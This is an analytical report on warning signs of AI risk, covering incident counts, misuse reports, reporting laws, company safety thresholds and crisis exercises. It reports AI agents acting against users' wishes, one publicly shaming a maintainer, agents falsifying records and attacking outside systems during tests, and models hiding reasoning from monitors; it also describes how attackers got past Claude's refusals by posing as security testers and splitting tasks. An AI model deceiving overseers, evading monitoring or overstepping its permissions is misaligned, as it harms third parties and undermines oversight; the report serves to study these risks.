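A few striking cases can't show whether agents are misbehaving more often. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study for the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, tried to measure the trend. It used 3.4 million posts collected from the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. Each post mentioned AI alongside words suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat.

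A cheap language model discarded all but 183,420 posts, and a stronger one scored the rest out of 9. To score 5, a post had to contain clear evidence that an AI system had acted against someone's wishes or hidden something, and ordinary error had to be the less likely explanation. After merging duplicates and removing experiments, the researchers had 698 incidents. Of these, 516 scored exactly 5 and none scored 9. In the only incident to score 8, a volunteer rejected an agent's contribution to popular software, and the agent published a blog post shaming the volunteer.

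The researchers checked the model's scores against those of two human experts on 52 posts. The model's scores matched the experts' joint scores slightly better than the experts' individual scores matched each other. This suggests that the model applied the rules consistently, but it can't show that the posts were true.

Other collections have different rules for what they include. The AI Incident Database accepts harms and near harms from AI systems in real use. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention, and scores each for overreach and deception. Twenty-five of the cases involve both. The OECD counts incidents and hazards that appear in the news.

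| Collection | Main source | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Posts on X | 698 in five months |
| AI Incident Database | Mostly news reports | 148 added from May to July 2026 |
| METR | Cases its staff find | 44 |
| OECD | News articles | About 18,900 |

The number of entries in an incident database is a poor measure of danger. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) placed only 11 of the database's 148 new entries in the group for agents and cybersecurity, compared with 27 for scams and impersonation. The attack on Hugging Face, which involved 700 agents, counts as a single entry, as does a set of advertisements that falsely showed a celebrity endorsing food and clothes.

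Editors' choices also affect the totals. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, because Atherton read about faked election videos there and then searched the local press for earlier cases. That search accounts for part of the increase from the 101 entries added in Atherton's roundup for August to October 2025 and the 108 added in the one for the following three months.

### The missing denominator

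Like the Institute's warning levels, counts of public reports can rise just because people use AI more. The number of reports depends on several things at once:

reports = tasks × incidents per task × share noticed × share made public

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month they studied and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. To check whether people were simply talking about the subject more, they also counted all the posts that had passed the first filter. The number of those posts rose 1.7-fold, and the number that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, so growing attention alone probably doesn't explain the increase in incidents.

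Growing use might still explain the rise in reports. If people gave agents three times as many tasks in the last month as in the first, and were 1.6 times as likely to post a screenshot when something went wrong, reports would rise 4.8-fold with no change in the agents' behavior. The study has no data on how much people used agents, so it can't distinguish this explanation from a real decline in safety.

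The project has since recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, according to Eastern Eye, and the project's staff think the true number is higher. Most reports come from software developers. To report an incident, a user has to notice it, recognise that it matters and post about it on X, and someone who uses an agent to manage invoices may do none of these things.

In the OECD's figures, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This seems to show the opposite trend, but a stock market boom could produce the same result by adding stories about AI companies. The number of news articles about AI is no better a measure of how much people use it than the number of angry posts is.

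Only the companies can count tasks and so calculate how often incidents occur. In Anthropic's first search, six of 141,006 test runs had led to an intrusion, or about one in 23,500. This rate is hard to apply elsewhere because it would probably be much higher among runs where the connection was open and the target was out of reach. Companies also hold the evidence that explains an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that public reports usually leave out an agent's reasoning and browser history. Until companies publish rates, public collections of incidents are most useful for finding new kinds of behaviour.

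### Misuse and the older method

Misuse involves the kind of preparations Grabo's method was designed to detect. For each preparation, analysts can work out who is likely to see it and what, other than misuse, might explain it.

| Preparation | Possible indication | Who might see it | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | Approaches to people with rare skills | Colleagues, informants, online moderators | Ordinary hiring |
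| Acquiring | Accounts in false names; purchases that don't fit the buyer | AI companies, suppliers, banks | A wish for privacy; a new business |
| Testing | Repeated attempts to get round a model's safeguards; small trial attacks | AI companies, security firms | Security research |
| Communicating | Instructions, threats or boasts | Police, intelligence services | Fiction or bravado |

AI companies now collect this intelligence because some of the preparation takes place in conversations with their models. Atherton's list includes a school stabbing in Finland in May 2025 that the attacker had reportedly used ChatGPT to plan. But many people ask a chatbot about violence because they are writing a novel or following the news, so one conversation is rarely strong evidence that the user is planning an attack.

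The companies' threat reports describe some of the misuse they find. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) says that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. The networks had mostly used AI to speed up familiar methods. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a more worrying case, in which a criminal used Anthropic's coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. By July 2026, Atherton had listed a ransomware operation that a language model reportedly ran.

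### An espionage campaign

Anthropic detected its best-known misuse case in mid-September 2025 and described it that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company concluded with high confidence that the attackers were a group backed by the Chinese state. They chose about 30 targets worldwide, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and built a system that let Claude operate ordinary hacking tools.

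The attackers got round Claude's training, which should have made it refuse, by posing as employees of a security firm testing its clients' defences and by dividing the work into small tasks that looked routine. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and collected passwords. It sorted the stolen data by likely value and wrote notes so that the attackers could return later.

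Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each operation, for example to approve the move from scouting to attack. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic investigated for ten days, during which it closed accounts, alerted the affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

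Each request alone was a weak sign of misuse, because honest security testers ask for the same things every day. The overall pattern was a much stronger sign, because the accounts sent thousands of requests, often several per second, about organisations that had no reason to share a tester.

The discovery came too late for the organisations the group had already entered, but it gave everyone else strategic warning that a few people could now run an operation that had previously needed a skilled team. Other defenders got less practical help, because Anthropic published no technical traces they could search for in their own networks. Outsiders also had to take Anthropic's account largely on trust.

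Threat reports also have the denominator problem. They describe operations that a company caught, so an increase in reported cases may only mean that the company has hired more investigators. People can also download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where no AI company sees what they ask.

### Biological preparations

A biological attack would probably leave more physical traces than a cyber attack. A group might look for people with laboratory training, rent suitable premises, and order equipment or biological materials that don't fit its stated business. Its members might fall ill without explanation or have an accident. Thousands of legitimate laboratories do most of these things, so the best sign is usually a mismatch, such as a specialised order from a buyer with no research programme.

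A visible warning sign may not help if nobody knows how to interpret it. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo, and neighbours complained about the smell. Officials visited but did not discover the cause. The strain was harmless, and the release became widely known only after the cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

AI could weaken some indicators. If a model can give advice that once required a specialist, a group needs to recruit fewer people and has fewer members who might reveal its plans. The group still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work, so suppliers, including companies that make DNA to order, become more important sources of warning. They can't judge an order well without knowing who the customer is, and one supplier may see only part of what a group is buying.

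### More software flaws, but how much more danger?

Software flaws show why a rising count may be a poor warning indicator. Clubic, a French technology site, reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

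Neither the total number of recorded flaws nor the share that attackers exploit is enough on its own to judge the danger. If the share was 1.4% in both years, attackers exploited about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026 and fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025. Defenders have to deal with roughly twice as many attacked flaws, though nearly 99% of the new discoveries have not led to a known attack. The 2026 figure may rise, since attackers have had little time to use the latest flaws.

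More recorded flaws can be good news, because people can only fix flaws they know about, but the benefit depends on how fast they respond. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, published by Infosecurity Magazine in November 2026, reports VulnCheck's critical review of the ledger. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the total were marked as fixed.

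Most of the reported flaws still have no recorded fix, even though the people responsible for the software received precise warnings about them. Some fixes may be missing from the ledger, and maintainers need time to check each report. Better detection won't help much if volunteers who maintain software in their spare time can't keep up with the reports. Attackers with similar AI tools may find the same flaws before they are fixed.

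### Who has to report what

Two laws now require AI developers to report some incidents. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of the largest models. The EU AI Act has one set of reporting rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" and another for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The table covers the rules for general-purpose models.

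| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What they report | Death or injury from loss of control or from stolen or altered model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights |
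| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that these deadlines are too slow for an emergency, when officials may need information within hours or minutes. The definitions are a bigger problem for strategic warning, because most of them apply only after serious harm has occurred.

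None of Anthropic's four incidents clearly met California's definition. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the state counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic also found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

OpenAI's case comes closer to being reportable, because some agents falsified their records. California requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception reveals a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception may not apply. The developer still has to judge whether the risk had materially increased, and it has a clear conflict of interest in doing so.

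European law has a different gap, because the AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for sale, so lawyers could argue that the reporting duty did not apply to it. California law covers internal models somewhat better, since it also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

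The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would not cover most of the 2026 incidents. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it would require reports of events such as ten or more deaths, $100 million of damage or a model hiding its actions from monitors, but only when they occur outside structured testing. The companies were running tests when their agents broke into other organisations' systems, so they might not have to report even a more destructive escape.

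Many incidents would go unseen even if every developer obeyed these laws. A company can't report an incident that neither it nor the victim has noticed, and nobody has to report what a stranger does with a downloaded model. California keeps individual reports confidential and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027, so one company may not learn of another's near miss in time to check its own systems.

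Like the Institute's indicator list, the laws would largely miss passive loss of control, because a system that works as its developer intended may never cause an incident to report.

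## Warning thresholds and how decision-makers respond to them

The reporting laws in California and Europe mostly apply after serious harm has occurred, which is too late for strategic warning. Several AI companies have promised to act earlier, in safety frameworks that name a dangerous capability in advance and commit the company to stronger safeguards once a model has it. This resembles the alarm Grace thought people could build, where everyone knows beforehand what to do when it rings. But each company decides for itself whether its model has the dangerous capability, and it also pays for the safeguards.

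### A capability, a test and a safeguard

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from 2023. The version that applied in early 2025 required a set of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. The tests for this capability included trials that compared how well people could plan with and without the model. The safeguards made the model harder to misuse and its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, harder to steal.

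OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of danger, "high" and "critical". Under the April 2025 version, a model at the high level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the critical level also needs them during development. Safeguards during development matter for loss of control because a model can do harm before release, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described the general idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain capability, its developer must have certain protections in place or delay the model until they are ready. In a second paper that year, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky suggested capabilities that could serve as tripwires, such as the ability to guide a non-expert through making a biological weapon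 that could kill on a large scale. He wrote that a good tripwire had to lie on a plausible route to catastrophe, and the protections it triggered had to be demanding enough that applying them earlier would be premature. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company, so these papers are not a neutral assessment of company promises.

If-then commitments are attractive because people can agree on them while disagreeing about the danger. Someone who thinks a model that would trigger the commitment is twenty years away gives up nothing by promising to act if it appears. For the same reason, the promise is weak evidence of what a company will do when the model arrives and the protections are expensive.

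Tripwires of this kind mostly concern what a model can do when asked. The incidents of July 2026 were alarming because models took actions that nobody had requested. A model could stay below every capability threshold and still attack outsiders often, and a more skilful model could cross several thresholds while behaving better. Companies that want warning of loss of control therefore also need thresholds for conduct, such as a rate of unsanctioned actions in testing above which they would stop a release.

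### Acting without being sure

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with Level 3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for weapons. It had ruled this out for every earlier model. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. In one trial, people who used Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high at planning how to acquire a biological weapon as people who had only the internet. The new safeguards included filters that checked conversations for dangerous weapons questions, and limits on how fast data could leave the servers that held the model's weights, to slow any theft.

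The decision makes sense under the cost-loss rule, which says that a precaution with small drawbacks is worth taking even when disaster is unlikely. The filters used some extra computing power and blocked some innocent questions, and Anthropic could loosen them if later tests were reassuring. The decision also sensibly required the company to rule out danger before going without the precaution, so weak tests favoured caution. They would have favoured release if the company had needed to prove the model dangerous before acting.

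OpenAI applied a similar standard in August 2026, when it slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's position that month. Anthropic had concluded in a 186-page report that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards.

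About three weeks after news of the delay, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the critical threshold, but it still planned to release the model broadly soon. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), only trusted testers would initially get its most powerful hacking abilities. Crossing the highest level in OpenAI's framework led to a short delay and restricted access. That may have been enough, since restricting access to a model's dangerous abilities reduces the risk. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI spent the delay building good safeguards or deciding that weaker ones would do.

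"We can't rule it out" also becomes less informative over time, because as models improve, fewer tests can show that a model is incapable of something. If every new model triggers the warning, the warning no longer distinguishes between them, and staff may get used to it, as American travellers got used to a permanent orange alert. The same safeguards may still be right for all those models, but the company then needs a higher threshold to identify when they are no longer enough.

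### When stopping is expensive

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if a model needed safeguards it did not yet have, whatever its rivals were doing. Anthropic dropped these commitments in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the world could end up less safe. The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promised to publish regular reports on risk.

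A made-up example shows when this argument works. Suppose an AI disaster would do $1,000 billion of damage, five companies are equally likely to cause it, and a six-month pause would cost each of them $10 billion. If one company pauses and the others carry on as before, it removes a fifth of the danger. The pause is then worthwhile for the world if the chance of disaster is above 5%. But if customers move to its rivals and the rivals speed up in response, the pause might remove only a fiftieth of the danger, which would raise the threshold to 50%. If all five paused together, the threshold would return to 5%, because no rival would be left to speed up.

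When one AI company holds back, rivals sometimes step in. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models after the company refused some uses on safety grounds. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. This was a dispute over a customer, not a pause in training, but it shows how quickly business can move to a rival.

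Anthropic's argument is plausible, but it also suits the company's interests. How much a pause would help depends on how rivals would react. Anthropic has to guess at that, and it has billions of dollars at stake in the answer. Every other company can reason the same way. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) in September said companies keep building, despite the worries of their own senior staff, because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

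Anthropic applied a threshold early when the response placed little burden on it, then removed a much more burdensome response from its policy before having to carry it out. Both decisions are consistent with the cost-loss rule, but also with a company that accepts precautions only when they don't slow it down. Outsiders learned from the February decision not to count on one company stopping alone.

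### Who decides and who can check

In the 2025 versions of both frameworks, company leaders decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" made the decision. At OpenAI, an internal safety group advised senior executives, who decided under the oversight of a board committee. These leaders know the most about the models, but they are also responsible for the company's revenue.

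Decision-makers may not respond to warnings from their subordinates. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, OpenAI's failure was partly that its executives were not receptive to warnings.

Outsiders can check very little, and UK AISI and METR relied on companies to give them access. Models that stay inside a company are even harder to examine. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic used heavily for its own coding and data generation and had no plans to sell. A threshold that applied only to release would not cover such a model.

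The US government has mostly left the checking to the companies. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called it "morally binding", but a company that breaks it risks only embarrassment, not a fine. Basu reports that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It leaves tougher laws for later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

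Deciding case by case has drawbacks too. Investors interviewed for Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) objected to ad hoc government decisions about who could use the strongest models, and asked for clear rules. Such rules need tests, and the AI founder Siméon Campos warned that companies might game the tests. A regulator could make gaming harder by keeping some test questions secret while publishing the threshold and the required response.

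The European Union has gone further. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to investigate developers and fine them up to 3% of their yearly sales. A fine changes the calculation in the example above because it makes ignoring a threshold expensive for each company, whatever its rivals do. But a regulator can enforce a threshold only if it can tell when a model has crossed it.

### What makes a warning persuasive

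Even a good threshold is useful only if someone responds to it. In *Warning about War* (2019), Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto studied how decision-makers respond to warnings in foreign policy. They treat warnings as attempts to persuade, and compare those made by intelligence analysts, diplomats, campaigners and journalists. They disagree with accounts that mainly blame leaders for being unreceptive or lacking political will. They argue that a warning's success also depends on the kind of conflict, the political circumstances and the relationship between the person warning and the person listening.

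This complements Dahl's emphasis on receptive leaders by giving the warner part of the responsibility. A minister may reasonably discount a warning from an organisation with a history of exaggeration, or one that arrives without evidence in a week full of other emergencies. But people who learn to persuade can also do so when they are wrong, so leaders can't assume that a persuasive warning is true.

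In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy offer decision-makers a checklist for recognising a Cassandra, their term for an expert whose accurate warning is ignored. The name comes from the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Clarke had warned about al-Qaeda before September 2001 as the White House's counterterrorism chief. The checklist covers the warning, the decision-makers, the warner and the critics. A warner who deserves a hearing is typically a proven expert who reasons from data, questions accepted views and feels personally responsible for raising the alarm. Clarke and Eddy also consider it a bad sign when critics, without answering the evidence, reject the warning because nothing like it has happened before or say that now is not the time.

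On 25 July 1990, Charles Allen, the US national intelligence officer for warning, put the chance that Iraq would take military action against Kuwait at better than 60%. Senior officials gave more weight to Arab leaders' assurances that Saddam Hussein was bluffing. Iraq invaded on 2 August.

Clarke and Eddy built their checklist mainly from people who turned out to be right, so it can't show how many mistaken experts would also pass. Suppose that 5% of warnings are correct, and that 90% of people with a correct warning pass the test, as do 30% of people with a mistaken one. A pass then raises the chance that a warning is correct from 5% to about 14%. That is enough to justify a meeting and a request for more evidence, but perhaps not an expensive precaution. Clarke and Eddy also looked for people who might be Cassandras about future dangers, and their candidate for AI was Yudkowsky.

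Leaders hear an unusually wide range of claims about AI. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, interviewed senior national security figures for OpenAI. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, told them that decision-makers were torn between claims that AI will "end the human race" and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers. Another expert said, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." By this account, another report won't help much, and leaders need to use and practise with the systems themselves. OpenAI has an interest in governments adopting AI, but the diagnosis fits Grabo's observation that some leaders received warnings and did not absorb them.

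The companies' commercial interests make them awkward sources of warnings. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* contrasts their warnings with their release of bigger models and their plans to sell shares. In mid-2026, Amodei called for binding regulation and complained that policy was moving very slowly. A sceptical official might see a company's claim that its product is dangerously powerful as partly advertising.

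One way to judge such a warning is by what it cost the company. Basu reports that Anthropic told prospective investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies selling shares have strong legal reasons to list every serious risk they can think of. Delaying a product costs more than adding a paragraph to a prospectus, so a delay is better evidence that the company takes the risk seriously. Even then, a short delay during bad publicity may serve the company's interests.

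### Practising the decision

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a crisis exercise the institute ran in Washington on 8 April 2025. Participants played American agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign actors including China. They started with ambiguous intelligence that an AI company might have lost control of a system. They then faced signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure, and the possibility that China had developed AGI. One participant, Peter Huang, concluded that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of this, and doubted that anyone could write one to cover every case.

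The Institute for Security and Technology concluded from this and a second exercise that policymakers lacked knowledge of what losing control of AI could involve. It already suspected this and ran the exercises to test it. It published no scores or comparison group, so the exercises illustrate the lack of knowledge better than they measure it.

RAND, an American research organisation, ran a more fully documented series of exercises over two months from spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour scenario called Robot Insurgency. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts from RAND and elsewhere, played the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security.

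In the first half of the exercise, a cyber attack on vehicles, drones, robots, water and power had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. Participants in every run argued about the culprit, because they wanted to mobilise against China if it had attacked, but needed its help to lock down networks quickly if an AI system was acting alone. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had begun taking over factories.

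Participants identified some steps that made sense whoever was behind the attack, such as protecting military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised and preparing to disable dangerous robots. They also wanted to switch off particular systems without shutting down the whole country, but thought the government had little ability to do so. They did not know which equipment was most vulnerable, and they would need help from its manufacturers, some of them foreign. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second half.

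European officials had similar trouble in a less extreme scenario. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had public funding, for large-scale cyber attacks. Later, a competitor released the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, so restricting FlowGPT no longer solved the problem.

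Without an agreed definition of a crisis, the officials spent time debating whether they were in one. They had no independent way to judge the model, so they relied on what its developer chose to tell them. The government also had a stake in the company, and acting against it would have meant admitting that they had backed the wrong product. The officials wanted escalation thresholds agreed in advance, their own technical experts, and specific advice for the organisations most at risk instead of broad public warnings.

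RAND has also run Viral Uplift, an exercise on biological misuse. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists the capabilities that emerged from the exercise, including better biological surveillance and a way to track who has acquired dangerous AI capabilities. These would supply the physical indications that matter most when a small group prepares an attack.

Exercises like these are good at exposing missing plans and unclear responsibilities, but they are poor evidence of how leaders would respond to strategic warning. In RAND's scenario people were already dead, and in the European one the attacks were under way, so neither required a leader to order disruptive measures while everything still looked normal. The players also knew that an exercise would involve a crisis. A better test of receptivity would give officials weak and mostly false warning signs over several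 months, mixed with their ordinary work, and record which ones they acted on.

### Planning for an emergency

RAND published its main proposals on loss of control in July 2025 in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). The report found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or which signs would best warn of it. Company frameworks handled escalation differently, and there was no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

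To improve detection, RAND recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition and a set of criteria, make tests more reliable, and track large amounts of computing power. It recommends that developers write and rehearse escalation procedures and prepare ways to contain a system quickly, since containment may fail once the system controls significant resources. It also recommends that governments consider mandatory reporting, protect employees who raise concerns, and give them a channel for doing so.

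Events in 2026 supported several of these recommendations. At OpenAI, one team had evidence of the agents' activity while others dealt with the crash it caused. A rehearsed escalation procedure might have prevented this. A protected channel would also have given worried employees an alternative to the press. Reporting rules have since taken effect in California and the EU, but they do not cover most near misses.

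RAND recommends setting warning thresholds but does not suggest what they should be or what a government should do at each one. The Institute for Security and Technology has published warning levels but left concrete measures for later publications. An official using both would still have to decide, for instance, whether Level 3 justifies ordering a company to disconnect a system and who could give that order.

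Part of such a plan is easy to write because some steps cause little disruption. If an agent under test makes an unexplained connection to the internet, staff can cut the connection, save the logs and tell a named official the same day, without knowing the agent's motive. Stopping a company's training runs would need stronger evidence, and shutting down data centres across a country would need more still. The RAND players looked for steps that suited every possible attacker, which suggests that governments could prepare the plan's early steps now.

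Governments have made some general preparations. In testimony published as *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre of RAND urged the US Senate to plan for loss of control. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) takes this as a sign that Chinese authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI. The listing shows that officials recognise the danger, but it is weak evidence that they could respond to it.

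### Three warnings in 2026

Three recent warnings from inside the AI industry met very different responses. In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI described employees' fears that unreleased models were too unsafe (Mills, 2026). On 5 December, the two companies confirmed in a joint statement that they had told the US government about weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The agent incidents that became public from July onwards were also a warning, and regulators were still responding to them in December.

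| | Employees' fears | Weak encryption | Agent incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | People close to the internal debates | Anthropic and OpenAI | Both companies and UK AISI |
| Content | The strongest unreleased models may be too hard to control | Some widely used encryption has mathematical weaknesses | Agents under test acted against outside organisations |
| Main recipient | Company executives, through the press | US government, then operators of computer systems | Regulators and the public |
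| Action called for | Disputed, from better safeguards to no new training | Move to newer encryption | No single action |
| Response | General assurances; new safety requirements at OpenAI | Official call for immediate upgrades; faster deadlines at both companies | Some tests paused; voluntary US accord; US and EU inquiries |

The employees had the best access to evidence. Mills reports that recent models were difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them. But the sources were anonymous, so readers can't apply Clarke and Eddy's test to them. The sources also disagreed about the remedy, with some thinking the problem was fixable and others wanting companies to stop training new models.

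A third proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies. This would make misuse by customers harder but would do much less about loss of control, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were already inside a company. Anthropic's spokesperson also told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company added that it might slow down or hold back and had already delayed training a recent model to improve security. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. In these replies, neither company named a test result that would make it stop.

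The encryption warning was much easier to act on because cryptographers had already developed replacements that the newly found weaknesses don't affect. These are the post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist future quantum computers. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for an immediate speed-up in adopting them, and eight large technology companies backed the call. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the deadline for their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. They withheld their methods and exact findings to avoid helping attackers, so most recipients have to take the warning on trust.

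Officials and companies confused people about how serious a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption was. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes what happened. On Monday, Anthropic announced that its models had found the attack, which independent cryptographers considered impractical. On Wednesday, the NSA urged everyone to hurry towards post-quantum encryption, while a separate government statement that day denied any "immediate and widespread threat". Someone who followed the news casually could have concluded that post-quantum encryption was broken and that they should install it at once.

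Bitcoin plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies soared as investors tried to work out what the warnings meant. The joint statement on Saturday explained that the two discoveries were unrelated. In Grabo's terms, the recipients knew they had been warned but not how urgent the danger was. The officials could have avoided much of this by publishing the explanation with the first call to upgrade, and a rough timetable for which systems to change first.

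The companies responded quickly to the agent incidents. Fortune (2026) reported that both had paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. Governments took longer. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has subpoenaed both companies. In October, the European Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the AI Office had requested information from them. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office made the request after judging the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

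Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal European investigations could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. Because the AI Act exempts research, the Commission may have to argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal work properly. An investigation that starts five months after the first disclosure is a slow response to a warning, but it could establish, before the next incident, whether the law covers this kind of testing.

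International arrangements are less developed. France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies in November 2026. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no common risk limits, so a government that receives an alert will have no agreed basis for deciding whether to act.

### Slow leaders or vague warnings?

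One explanation for this record is that leaders are slow to heed warnings. In February 2026, when several AI insiders issued warnings, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that the subject "hardly registers in the White House and Congress". After the summer's incidents, Washington's main public response was to let the industry police itself. The British think tank Chatham House (2026) argues that lasting international rules usually follow a disaster, as nuclear safety agreements followed Chernobyl and new banking rules followed the 2008 financial crisis. It thinks rapid progress on AI rules may also have to wait for a crisis.

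Those examples start from rules that followed disasters, so they can't show that foresight usually fails. In Grace's ozone example, several countries acted before anyone discovered the ozone hole. Congress also paid some attention to AI risk. In September 2025, two senators from different parties introduced a bill that treated loss of control as a risk for the Department of Energy to evaluate.

The rival explanation is that the warnings did not include a recommended action or its downsides. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that even a 5% chance of the worst outcome should make loss of control a national priority. That is a kind of threshold, but "priority" could mean a new committee or a ban on training. Officials in the European exercises asked for practical information. The encryption warning, which included a specific remedy, got a response within days of becoming public.

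The encryption warning had other advantages besides clarity. The replacement already existed, the cost was spread across thousands of organisations, and nobody had to give up a lead over a competitor. Anthropic's old commitment to pause was also clear, since it named both the trigger and the action, but the company withdrew it because of the disadvantage of acting alone. Vague wording and inattention therefore can't fully explain how decision-makers have responded to warnings, since Anthropic's commitment was clear and the company had thought about the danger more than most.

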